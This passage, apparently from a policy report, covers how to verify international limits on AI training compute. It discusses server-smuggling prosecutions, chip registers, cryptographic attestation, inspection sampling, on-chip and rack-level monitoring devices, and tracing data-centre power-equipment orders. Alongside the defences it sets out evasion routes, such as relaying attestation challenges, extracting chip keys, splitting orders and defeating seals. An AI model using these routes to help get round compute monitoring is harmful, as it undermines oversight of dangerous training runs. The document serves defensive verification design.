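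In the three cases where prosecutors have given details, the servers were real, and so was at least the first company to receive them. The paperwork named an acceptable final user, but the servers went elsewhere. Accurate factory records would not have prevented this. Steps 1 and 2 of the register would have produced an entry that looked correct but named the wrong company, and only a later check could have exposed the problem.

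Some of the money also came from a shipping company, which would not usually need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of AI servers. It is at least worth asking why a financier would pay for someone else's order, so a register should record who paid for a machine as well as who received it.

These cases also tend to involve insiders. In the Supermicro-linked and Taiwanese cases, prosecutors have charged people who worked for the companies that were supposed to run the checks, and in the EarthMade case they have charged the seller. A sales manager has good commercial reasons to approve a large order, so the people who approve buyers, and especially those who inspect them, should have incomes that don't depend on the sale.

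Export control cases are an imperfect guide to how well a register for AI training would work. Inspectors in these cases had limited access to companies abroad, while a treaty or domestic law could give a verifier the right to enter any registered site, which would make a register stronger than the present system. But the alleged smugglers were brokers and company staff, whereas a government that wanted to cheat could protect a hidden site from inspectors and forge official papers. Undetected cases are also missing from the record, so a verifier can't use the known ones to estimate how often diversion succeeds.

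### What sellers have to check today

American export rules bar a company from making a sale if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will break them. The Commerce Department publishes lists of "red flags", warning signs that require a seller to ask further questions before shipping.

In guidance of 13 May 2025 on advanced AI chips, the department says it is a red flag if a data center does not or cannot affirm that it has the infrastructure to run the servers, such as enough electricity, cooling and space.

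This question could be powerful for large orders. At $281,000 per server, the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro-linked case would buy about 8,900 servers, which at 10 kW each would need about 90 MW, not counting cooling. Few companies have 90 MW to spare, and a seller could ask to see the buyer's grid connection agreement. But the red flag tests only whether the sale is plausible. A buyer with a real data center could still send the servers elsewhere, and a buyer without one could say it will store them until a site is ready.

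Sellers have added their own checks. According to Tom's Hardware, Supermicro's Taiwanese subsidiary sells servers with NVIDIA's B300 chip only to approved buyers, who must sign an agreement not to pass the chips on to forbidden users. Larger orders also require a visit to the customer. The threshold is eight or more servers according to Tom's Hardware, but more than eight according to ABC News, which cites the prosecutors' document.

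Either version covers fairly small purchases, since eight of these servers hold 64 GPUs. But without a shared register, a buyer can stay under the threshold by splitting an order between sellers.

NVIDIA was reportedly tightening its server checks further by July 2026, according to the headline of Chen's *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (2026). The company also refuses to service diverted machines. Gerut's *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (2026) quotes an NVIDIA spokesperson who gave this as one reason why smuggling is "a losing proposition". Refusing service probably makes smuggled servers more expensive to run, though buyers evidently still want them.

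The refusal could also help a verifier decide which companies to inspect. Large fleets of GPUs always have some failures, so a company that supposedly runs 5,000 servers but never sends in a part for repair is a good candidate.

All these duties apply around the time of the sale. A register would add a continuing duty to account for the machine, and this duty would pass to each new holder.

### Why a working machine proves more than a label

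An inspector who counts boxes or reads serial numbers learns very little about the machines inside, because someone can move a sticker from one server to another, and a replica looks like the original from the outside. Visual checks do force an evader to buy and store replicas instead of leaving the warehouse empty. But a convincing metal box costs so little compared with a server that sells for $281,000 that the expense is hardly a deterrent.

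A cryptographic challenge is much harder to fake. It requires a secret key inside each accelerator, which the manufacturer puts there and which never leaves the chip. NVIDIA's data center GPUs have contained such a key since the H100, mainly so that customers can confirm that they are using a genuine chip. The register holds the matching public key. The test then takes four steps:

1. The inspector switches the server on and connects a laptop to it.
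2. The laptop sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The chip uses its secret key to compute a signature for that number.
4. The laptop checks the signature against the public key in the register.

Only the chip with the right key can produce a valid signature, and a recording of an earlier test won't pass because the number to be signed is new each time. A non-working replica can't produce a signature at all. Since every chip has a different key, an operator also can't present the same machine at two sites under two names.

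A valid signature does not prove where the chip is, because a fake server with a network connection could forward the random number to the real chip in another country and send back the signature. The inspector should therefore disconnect the server from every network before the test, or measure very precisely how long the signature takes to arrive, as some proposed location-reporting chips would do. The inspector should also run a short, demanding calculation that one GPU could not finish in the known time that eight working GPUs take.

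The challenge works only if the keys stay secret. If someone at the manufacturer copied them, or a laboratory extracted them from the chips, a cheap device could imitate an expensive accelerator. That is much harder than moving stickers, but a government might attempt it.

### How many servers to check

An inspector does not need to test every machine. Suppose that a share p of the registered servers is missing and that the inspector picks n servers at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − p of landing on a server that is present, so

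Probability of finding at least one gap = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5 percent of the servers are missing, the probability that 59 checks find at least one missing server is 1 − 0.95^59, or just over 95 percent. With 58 checks, it is just under 95 percent. The table gives the number of checks needed to reach 95 percent when a different share of the servers is missing.

| Share of servers missing | Checks needed for 95 percent |
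|---|---|
| 20 percent | 14 |
| 10 percent | 29 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 |

These numbers hold for any large fleet, whether it has 10,000 servers or a million. A small fleet needs somewhat fewer checks, because each check covers a noticeable part of the total. If five of a site's 100 servers are missing, 45 checks are enough.

Above all, the calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the sample. An operator who has 95 percent of the servers can easily show 59 real ones, so a sample the operator picks wouldn't reveal that the rest are missing. Advance notice causes a similar problem if the operator has time to bring machines back. The inspector should draw the serial numbers on arrival and count any server the operator can't produce that day as a gap, at least until the operator explains it.

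The sum also assumes that the register is complete, because a server without an entry can't appear in the sample.

Finally, it assumes that a check always detects a missing server. If a replica fools the inspector half the time, a gap of 5 percent becomes as hard to detect as one of 2.5 percent, and the inspector needs 119 checks instead of 59. If replicas always fool the inspector, no number of checks is enough.

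This last assumption matters in the Supermicro-linked case. The $510 million that prosecutors say went to China in those few weeks is about a fifth of the company's total purchases. If at least that share of the servers was missing, 14 cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen servers would very probably have revealed it, whereas a visual check of every server might not have.

The 2024 review of 11 transactions had both problems. If 5 percent of the transactions had been illegal, a reviewer who chose 11 at random and recognised every illegal one would still have had only a 43 percent chance of finding any. The reviewer also examined transactions, where the allegedly false documents would have appeared to be in order.

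A 5 percent gap may be far too large to tolerate. In the earlier example of a cluster with 100,000 H100s, 5 percent is 5,000 chips, which could do about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a month. That is five times the 10^24 limit in the strictest of the proposed agreements. A verifier should therefore work out how many missing chips would be enough to break the rule, and then calculate how large a sample it needs to detect a gap of that size.

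Checking a national register would require a large sample. If 1,000 servers with eight H100s each were missing from a fleet of a million, they would make up only 0.1 percent of it but could do about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a month. For a 95 percent chance of detecting at least one missing server, inspectors would have to test 2,995 servers, probably at hundreds of sites.

Some gaps would have innocent causes. If 1 percent of servers are absent because of repairs or clerical mistakes, a sample of 59 servers has a 45 percent chance of including at least one absent server. A single gap should therefore lead to a larger sample at that site and a request for the repair papers, rather than an immediate accusation.

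Remote challenges could reduce travel. If the chips can reply over a network, the verifier could test every registered machine each week and visit only a random sample to confirm that the machines are at their registered locations.

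## Monitoring hardware that could be fitted during server assembly

Remote tests of this kind rely on what researchers call hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are parts of a chip or server, or devices attached to one, that report or limit its use. Some could show what a machine computes as well as confirm that it exists.

The mechanisms differ most in when they must be installed. A secret key or a protected area of memory has to be designed into the chip before it is manufactured. An assembler could add a sealed enclosure, a separate security processor or a device that copies network traffic while building the server or rack. Seals, cameras, new software and slower network equipment could be added to a data center that is already running.

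A mechanism that requires a new chip would not cover the roughly 20 million AI chips that already exist, and a new generation of chips takes years to make up most of the world's computing power. Assembly is the last time someone other than the owner has the server open, so it is a natural time to add anything the chip lacks.

### Features inside the chip

Secure boot controls which firmware, or basic software, a chip will run. The manufacturer permanently stores a public key in the chip. When the chip starts, a small program that nobody can change uses this key to check the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. The firmware then checks the next program, and so on. If a signature is wrong, startup stops. Some chips also block older firmware, so that an owner can't reinstall a version with a known flaw.

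Firmware that the owner can't replace could keep a signed record of the chip's work. An entry for one hour might contain:

- a fingerprint of each program that ran (a short number computed from the program's code);
- fingerprints of the model at the start and end of the hour;
- the number of operations;
- a sequence number, so that a missing hour would be obvious;
- a signature made with the chip's secret key.

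A verifier with the records from every chip at a site could add up the operations in each run and compare the total with the limit. If the developer later hands over a model for testing, the verifier can use the fingerprints to check that it is the same model that was trained, though the fingerprints don't reveal the model itself.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that on-chip features could eventually leave smaller margins of error than other methods. Parts of the technology are already on sale. NVIDIA's Confidential Computing creates a protected area in which only approved code can run, mainly so that customers can keep their data secret from the cloud company. A government that owns the chips and can take them to a laboratory is much harder to defend against than a cloud company, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could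 withstand its attacks.

Even a perfectly secure record could be misleading, because a developer could disguise a forbidden program as a permitted one. Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved research problem.

Existing chips might support a simpler control, an operating licence in the firmware. The chip would work for a fixed time or number of operations and then stop until a regulator signed a new licence, which could arrive on a physical drive if the site has no internet connection. Scher and Thiergart consider the licence alone very unlikely to withstand a state's attempts to bypass it, though security cameras around the chips might make it effective.

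### Location from response times

The cryptographic challenge used to check registered machines can also give evidence of where a chip is, if a server at a known place measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

Greatest possible cable distance ≈ 100 km × response time in milliseconds

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can be at most about 500 km of cable away, which rules out China. The owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so the test can prove that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away. Forwarding the challenge to a chip in another country would take too long, but a device near the server could pass the test if it held a copy of the chip's key.

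Real networks add delays that make the location estimate less accurate. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building. Near a border it may not identify the country either; for example, it could not reliably distinguish a site in Singapore from one across the strait in Malaysia. Satellite positioning is more precise, but it needs an antenna on the chip, and its signals are easy to fake.

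A version of this technology is now in use. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Customers can use the software to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department. The software estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA has not said when the requirement will start.

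Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, or about 0.5 percent of the world's frontier AI chips. Because the customer runs the software, a smuggler could leave it off. A missing report from a GPU would still be a useful warning if NVIDIA or the government followed it up. NVIDIA says it will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) classes location tracking among the methods that need the agreement of hardware manufacturers. NVIDIA's announcement suggests how much one manufacturer can do by itself, since it can make monitoring a condition of doing business. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, NVIDIA had already done so in that region, where cloud providers had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

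### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require location checks through the Chip Security Act, which was introduced in May 2025 but was not yet law on 4 December 2026. The day before, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach it and two other bills to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act's chances look good.

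The Chip Security Act may not lead to any new hardware. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips abroad (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. The definition includes "periodic on-site audits", so the department could choose inspections alone. Rehman objects that periodic inspections need not be random or unannounced.

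Manufacturers disagree about what is feasible, at least in public. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays MIT Technology Review's interview with Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act. Foster said that NVIDIA representatives had answered the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though never in writing. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, had called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Fleet Intelligence makes the association's position harder to defend for rough location checks, but it doesn't settle whether the checks would withstand a government's attempts to defeat them.

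The Act would meet only part of the need for verifying a rule on AI training. It covers chips that leave the United States, so it would not apply to American data centers. It also concerns where chips are located, and a chip can take part in a forbidden training run without leaving its registered address.

### Devices an assembler could add

A tamper-evident enclosure shows whether someone has opened a server or touched a protected part. The simplest is a seal with a random pattern, which an inspector photographs and checks against the photo at the next visit. A stronger one contains a fine mesh of wires and a sensor that detects any break. A tamper-proof enclosure would also disable the chip if someone tampered with it.

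AI servers are awkward to seal because power cables, network cables and coolant pipes all have to enter the box, and technicians regularly replace failed parts. Each repair would need a witness, or the server would have to go back to an approved workshop. False alarms would be expensive if they caused the enclosure to destroy the hardware inside. If one enclosure in a thousand misfired each year, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose 100 GPUs a year.

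The most ambitious proposal combines an enclosure with a secure processor. Its designers call it a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It might work as follows:

1. The assembler seals the processor in with the accelerator and routes the accelerator's connections through it.
2. The developer declares what the accelerator is going to run.
3. The processor saves snapshots of the accelerator's memory and compares them with the declaration.
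4. It sends the verifier a signed result without revealing the model or the data.
5. If the work breaks the rule, or someone opens the enclosure, the processor cuts the connections or disables the accelerator.

The processor could also control which other chips the accelerator may communicate with, and so prevent an owner from building a large cluster without permission. Since the rule is software, the parties to an agreement could change it without replacing the device. But whoever controls the updates could also shut down a rival's data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action.

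A network tap is less intrusive. Chips that train a model together exchange large amounts of data, and a tap copies that data from the cable without changing it. A sealed device then checks whether the traffic fits the work that the developer declared. The device can't store all the traffic, because a group of 128 H100s in the example below sends 131 gigabytes per second, or about 340 million gigabytes in 30 days. It would have to store fingerprints of the traffic and a few complete samples. The verifier could then re-run the sampled moments on a small cluster that both sides trust and compare the results.

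Where the tap goes determines which training runs it can detect. The 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack exchange data through switches inside the rack, so a tap on the outside cables would miss all of that traffic. This hardly matters if the limit is 10^26 FLOP, because finishing a run of that size in a month takes 88 racks, which have to exchange data with each other. If the limit is 10^24 FLOP, a single rack could exceed it in 26 days without sending any training data through the tap. The monitoring would then have to be inside the rack, where an assembler could install it much more easily than an inspector could at a working site.

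Taps and other external devices may be the only way to monitor older chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that such devices might work on chips without built-in security, but consider it an open question whether they would cover every case.

### A speed limit between groups of chips

A verifier could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the speed of the links between groups of chips, which doesn't require looking at the data. Training a large model across many groups requires much faster links than answering text questions does. Scher and Thiergart design such a limit and work through an example with groups of 128 H100s and Meta's Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model).

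In ordinary training, each group has its own copy of the model and processes its own share of the text. It then calculates a correction, or gradient, for every parameter. The groups have to average their gradients before the next step, which comes 6.2 seconds later. At 2 bytes per gradient, each group must send and receive:

405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB/s

Text that goes into or comes out of a finished model takes up very little space. A group of 128 H100s can read about 40,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, and each token needs 17 bits:

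40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 85 KB/s

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. But developers can train with much less communication than this. In a method called DiLoCo, each group trains alone for many steps before it shares its changes, and other methods compress what the groups send. Scher and Thiergart assume that each approach saves a factor of 100 and that the savings multiply:

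131 GB/s ÷ 100 ÷ 100 = 13.1 MB/s

That reduces the gap from 1.5 million to about 154. The suggested limit is 1 megabit per second, or 125 KB/s, just above what inference needs. Even low-communication training would then run about 100 times slower, because an exchange that should take 10 minutes would take 18 hours.

The assumed savings are a rough guess. Researchers showed that DiLoCo could work with 500 steps between exchanges, but on a model with only 150 million parameters, and results with 1.1 billion parameters were somewhat worse. The compression result comes from fine-tuning, which means adjusting an already trained model. The savings may be smaller for a frontier model, or future methods may do better. Another hundredfold improvement would cut training's data rate to 131 KB/s, almost within the limit.

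Scher and Thiergart nonetheless expect a gap to remain, because text can also be made more compact. At one bit per token, which they consider achievable, inference would need only 5 KB/s, so the verifier could lower the limit. They also checked what would happen if the model's layers were instead divided among the groups, with each group passing intermediate results to the next. Even with hundredfold compression, this would process about 1,250 tokens per second under the limit, compared with 2.6 million in Llama's actual training.

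Under this limit, loading the model into a group's memory would take 75 days, so the operator would need short periods of fast transfer, perhaps every 48 hours. A developer could try to exchange gradients in those periods, but almost 28,000 training steps would fit between them, far more than the 500 steps between exchanges in the DiLoCo experiment. Equipment that allowed fast transfers into the group but not out of it would prevent this. Images and video need more bandwidth than text, so a site that generates them would need separate rules.

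The limit could weaken further if developers spent most of their training computation on generating text for a model to learn from, because capped groups could do that part and only a small share of the work would need fast links. Developers already use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at a task, and generating those attempts is a form of inference.

Newer hardware also makes the group size of 128 chips outdated. In 8-bit calculations, a Vera Rubin rack with 72 GPUs is about as fast as 640 H100s, or five of the groups in the example. A rule should therefore define groups by computing power. Keeping each group to the computing power of 128 H100s would mean dividing each Rubin rack into at least five parts, which would require changing the rack's internal connections. Allowing whole racks would be simpler, but too loose for a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

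Among the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include limits on network speed or delay, while four include on-chip verification.

### How ready the mechanisms are

Scher and Thiergart estimate how feasible each mechanism is and how long it would take to design and introduce. "High" feasibility means they know of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve the necessary innovation within a year.

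| Mechanism | Where it could go in | Feasibility | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique chip identity | Chip | High | 1–3 years |
| Protected area for approved code | Chip | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Location from response times | Chip, possibly existing ones | High | 2–4 years |
| Operating licence in firmware | Existing chips | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Tamper-evident protection | Chip, server or running site | High | 1–5 years |
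| Tamper-proof protection | Chip or server | Medium | 1–5 years |
| FlexHEG | Server, at assembly or later | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Sensors for network traffic or power | Running site | High | 1–3 years |
| Speed limit between groups | Rack or running site | High | Under 2 years |

These times assume that political will would be comparable to that behind the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that governments could easily find thousands of people to do the work. Scher and Thiergart call these "very optimistic assumptions" and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The estimates are better read as the length of an emergency programme than as forecasts from 2025. The job has also grown, from the few million chips that Scher and Thiergart thought sensors would have to cover to about 20 million now.

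A high rating also doesn't mean that a mechanism would survive an attack. Scher and Thiergart give location checks a high rating but aren't sure that current chips could protect their keys from someone with laboratory equipment. Baker and colleagues expect that evaders could get around both on-chip and external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Researchers still need to develop suitable taps, tamper-proof server enclosures and a method for proving from network traffic that a cluster ran only the declared work. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes and tests in which experts try to defeat the devices.

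NVIDIA's software shows that a company can collect locations from many chips. It provides little evidence about FlexHEGs, taps or speed limits, which have to work even if the machine's owner tries to defeat them.

### The assembler as installer

Assemblers are well placed to install these devices. A government could reach much of the supply of Rubin trays through Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron. These companies could check the monitoring device during their usual tests and enter its public key in the register. Installing the devices would slow assembly. If building a tray takes five minutes, an extra ten minutes to fit and seal a device would triple the time.

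However, a rival state has little reason to trust the result. If the United States and China agreed to limit training, Chinese inspectors would have to rely on devices that Taiwanese companies had installed in factories in Taiwan, Mexico and Texas. American inspectors would have the same problem with servers from China's IEIT Systems and Sugon. Each side could suspect that the other had weakened the devices in its own servers, or had added a way to spy on or disable foreign ones. Beijing already objects to American measures in this area. Chow (2026) reported in July, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that it had denounced the Chip Security Act and the two related bills as such a threat.

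Both sides could vet the device by agreeing on a public design, preferably a simple one, and each examining the finished parts. The need to examine it is a good reason to keep the device separate from the accelerator, because a small processor made with older technology is much easier to examine than a frontier GPU, whose designer may want to keep its details secret.

The verifier could then choose devices at random and take them apart. The 88 Rubin racks in the earlier example contain 1,584 compute trays. With one device per tray, the number of teardowns depends on the size of the run that an evader wants to hide:

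- A run of 10^25 FLOP in a month needs about nine racks, or 10 percent of the devices. Taking apart 29 devices gives a 95 percent chance of finding an altered one.
- A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only one rack, or about 1 percent of the devices. Even 59 teardowns would give only about a 50 percent chance.

A few dozen small processors are cheap enough to destroy, unlike the same number of GPU trays. But a teardown is useful only if the examiner can recognise an alteration, and a small change in a chip's circuits is harder to find than a missing part. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned chip with its design as an unsolved problem.

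Dividing the work between the assembler and a joint team would also help. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors could fit FlexHEGs to existing chips, or that the devices could be added as the chips are shipped to data centers. The assembler could leave a space and the right connectors in each tray, and the joint team could install and seal the device before delivery or on arrival. Neither state would then have to trust the factory with the most sensitive step, though the team would need enough staff to keep up with production.

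None of this protects the device after delivery, and the owner will have it for years. Cameras could watch the racks, and inspectors could check everything that enters or leaves the building, as they did at missile factories under the START nuclear treaty. Inspectors should also return without notice to examine the seals. An owner who can't open a server unobserved has little opportunity to attack the device inside. Limits on network speed need the same monitoring, because an owner could connect faster switches after assembly.

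## Orders for transformers, switchgear, generators and other power equipment

The developer of a data center may have to order its largest transformers before it orders any servers. A verifier could use these orders to learn of a new site two or three years before it opens. But utilities, factories and hospitals buy most of the same equipment, so an order alone may not show that the buyer is building a data center.

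### From the high-voltage line to the chip

A 100 MW site usually lowers its supply voltage in two stages. The substation transformer reduces it to medium voltage, usually 13 to 35 kilovolts, and switchgear divides the supply among circuits. Padmount transformers, which stand on concrete pads near the building, then reduce the voltage to the level used inside.

If the grid fails, automatic transfer switches connect the site to its diesel generators, and the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) supplies power until the generators take over. Busways (enclosed metal bars above the racks) carry electricity from the distribution units along each row. Converters in each rack, called power shelves, supply the servers with direct current.

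| Equipment | Some of the main makers | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Substation transformer | Hitachi Energy (Switzerland), Siemens Energy (Germany), HD Hyundai Electric (South Korea) | Utilities, power plants, heavy industry |
| Switchgear | ABB (Switzerland), Schneider Electric (France), Siemens (Germany) | Utilities and most large buildings |
| Padmount transformer | Eaton (Ireland), Prolec GE (Mexico), ERMCO (United States) | Factories, shops, vehicle charging stations |
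| Backup generator | Caterpillar and Cummins (United States), Rolls-Royce (United Kingdom) | Hospitals, factories, telecom companies |
| UPS | Schneider Electric, Vertiv (United States), Eaton | Hospitals, banks, chip factories |
| Busway and distribution unit | Legrand (France), Schneider Electric, Eaton | Factories, office towers |
| Rack power shelf | Delta and Lite-On (Taiwan), Megmeet (China) | Ordinary cloud data centers |
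| Large chiller | Carrier (United States), Daikin (Japan) | Hospitals, hotels, offices |
| Gas turbine | GE Vernova (United States), Siemens Energy, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries (Japan) | Utilities, oil and gas companies |
| Fuel cell | Bloom Energy (United States) | Hospitals, factories, shops |
| Large battery | CATL and BYD (China), Tesla (United States) | Utilities, solar and wind farms |

Transformer manufacturing is far less concentrated than chip manufacturing. The consultancy Rystad Energy counts more than 260 makers of power transformers with around 400 plants, according to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*. Large gas turbines are the most concentrated item in the table, because the three makers listed build most of them.

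Gas turbines, fuel cells and batteries matter most at sites that make their own power. Batteries may also be evidence of what a site does. Benson and Surbella explain in *The Power Problem Behind AI* that the processors in a training cluster speed up and slow down together, which can change the load by hundreds of megawatts almost at once. These swings can damage turbines and destabilise a grid, and a large battery absorbs them. They consider this need unique to large companies that train AI, but they work for Emerson, which sells control systems for such sites, so "unique" may be too strong. Still, a battery of 50 MW or more at a site with no solar or wind farm is at least a reason to ask whether the site trains AI.

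Chiller orders are useful to check alongside orders for power equipment, because a data center needs so much cooling for its size. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10 MW of AI chips covers about 2,000 square metres, and it may use cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. A verifier could therefore compare a chiller order with the floor area of the building it is for. This test is weaker for sites near 1 MW, which can use the same air-cooled chillers as a supermarket or hotel. It may also miss some new sites, because Vera Rubin racks can run on water at 45°C, which outdoor coolers can supply without a chiller in many climates.

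### What a 100 MW site would order, and when

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie has forecast how much equipment the largest cloud companies' US data centers will need. Its figures for 2025, as reported by the American Public Power Association, include 1,573 padmount transformers, 786 sets of medium-voltage switchgear, 786 automatic transfer switches and 1,966 distribution units. That is about one set of switchgear, one transfer switch and 2.5 distribution units for every two padmount transformers.

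The table applies those ratios to a 100 MW site with about 90 MW of computing equipment. The other quantities are rough engineering assumptions. Transformer sizes are in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are close to megawatts for a data center.

| Equipment | Quantity | Basis | Order before opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation transformers | 3 of 60 MVA | Any two can carry the site | 3 years |
| Padmount transformers | 60 of 2.5 MVA | Includes some spare capacity | 2 years |
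| Medium-voltage switchgear | 30 sets | Wood Mackenzie's ratio | 16 months |
| Automatic transfer switches | 30 | Wood Mackenzie's ratio | 2 years or more |
| Distribution units | 75 | Wood Mackenzie's ratio | 2 years or more |
| Backup generators | 40 of 3 MW | Whole site, with spares | 2 years or more |
| UPS units | 70 of 1.5 MW | All computing, with spares | 2 years or more |
| Rack power shelves | 1,600 to 3,200 | 400 Vera Rubin racks with four to eight each | With the racks |

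If the site also used conventional chillers, it would need about 15 with 7 MW of cooling each.

The last column adds six months for installation and testing to the delivery time. The delivery times for substation transformers (128 weeks) and switchgear (44 weeks) are averages from a Wood Mackenzie survey in the second quarter of 2025, reported in Power Magazine's *Transformers in 2026*. The figure for padmount transformers, about 75 weeks, comes from Wood Mackenzie's somewhat older *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. For the other items, the table uses the low end of the 18 to 36 months that Wood Mackenzie gives for critical components in general.

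Delivery times vary widely between suppliers. pv magazine (2026) reports waits of up to four years for high-capacity transformers, while Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest. Power Peak Digest reports that the Chinese maker JSHP has delivered medium-sized units to the United States in six months and very large ones in a year. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told Power Magazine that there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the buyer approves the drawings. Tarver profits from such sales, but JSHP's deliveries suggest that short waits are possible for buyers who accept unfamiliar suppliers, as an evader probably would.

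Supply also seems to be improving. Rystad expects manufacturers to add nearly 200 GVA of annual capacity in 2026, and thinks the longest waits could shorten within a year. Standard medium-voltage switchgear now takes 24 to 32 weeks to deliver. Shorter waits would give a verifier less warning.

Long waits can also make it harder for a verifier to tell from an order where equipment will go or who will use it. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest AI sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, less than the average wait for a substation transformer. Developers therefore have to order some equipment before they have a site, or take over someone else's order. For example, according to *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026), the oil company Chevron ordered seven gas turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the agreement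 to supply Microsoft with their electricity. The original order could not have named Microsoft as the user. A verifier would need a second report, with the delivery address, when the maker ships the equipment.

### How many other orders look the same

Data centers are becoming much more important customers for electrical equipment. Penrod (2026), *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*, takes its growth figure from the American manufacturer Hubbell. Wood Mackenzie estimates that data centers made up just under 2 percent of the US market in 2020 and could make up as much as 40 percent by 2030. Figures from the same consultancy in Bloomberg's *AI Power-Gear Spending in US Surging Up to $65 Billion* (2026) imply a share of 30 percent, or $65 billion out of $215 billion.

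The two accounts disagree about the starting point. Bloomberg says data centers spent $2.6 billion in 2025, while the American Public Power Association describes growth from $20 billion. The larger figure is more plausible. A rise from $2.6 billion to $65 billion would be 25-fold, but Wood Mackenzie expects the number of transformers and switches for the largest cloud companies to grow about sixfold by 2030.

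Shares of spending don't show how many innocent orders a verifier would have to look through. For substation transformers, a rough estimate is possible:

- Wood Mackenzie expects US data center capacity to grow from 24 to 110 GW between 2026 and 2030, or about 21.5 GW a year.
- Three 60 MVA transformers per 100 MW means 1.8 MVA per megawatt, so these sites need about 39 GVA of transformers a year.
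- If the rest of the world builds as much again, the total is about 77 GVA.
- The world's factories can make 4,700 GVA of power transformers a year, according to Rystad.

Data centers would then take 1.6 percent of the transformers of this size that the factories could make, or 3.3 percent of those made if the factories ran at half capacity. Counting transformers for new power plants that serve data centers would raise the share somewhat.

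For padmount transformers, the ratio of other purchases to data center purchases depends on whether the verifier can ignore small units. Power Magazine reports that roughly 40 million American distribution transformers are past their expected service life. If utilities replace only 1 percent of them a year, those replacements alone come to 400,000 purchases, or about 250 for each of the 1,573 units for the largest cloud companies' sites. Most of the old transformers are small, though. If 99 percent of the replacements are too small for a data center, 4,000 remain, or about 2.5 for each data center unit and 150 for every 100 MW site.

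New factories and storm repairs would add to both counts. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reports that US spending on factory construction rose 96 percent in three years, and that weather disasters costing at least a billion dollars increased from eight in 2014 to 27 in 2024. A hurricane could produce thousands of urgent transformer orders in a month.

A combination of orders is much more informative than any single one. Suppose that 1,000 addresses in a country order enough transformer capacity for a 100 MW site in a year, and that 50 of them are data centers. Each data center is then hidden among 19 other addresses. Now suppose the verifier keeps only addresses that also order at least 50 MW of UPS equipment and 50 MW of backup generators:

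| | Data centers | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the transformers | 50 | 950 |
| Share that also ordered the UPS equipment and generators | 90 percent | 1 percent |
| Remaining addresses | 45 | about 10 |

The verifier can rule out a utility's substation because it needs little UPS equipment, and a hospital campus because it rarely needs 50 MW of any equipment. The remaining ten sites that aren't data centers might mostly be chip factories. If the owners have already declared 43 of the 45 data centers, the verifier has about 12 addresses to visit, including the two undeclared data centers.

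These percentages are guesses, but they don't have to be exact for the method to work. Even if 5 percent of the other sites passed, the verifier would have about 50 addresses to visit, which is manageable for a country.

The five missed data centers could include the one an evader is using for training. A training run can save its progress and restart after a power cut, so an evader could do without diesel generators and most of the UPS equipment. The method therefore needs a broader test that includes sites ordering transformers and cooling but little backup power equipment. The evader could also order each item through a different company, so the method needs delivery addresses from all of the suppliers to link the orders.

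### Equipment made for AI racks

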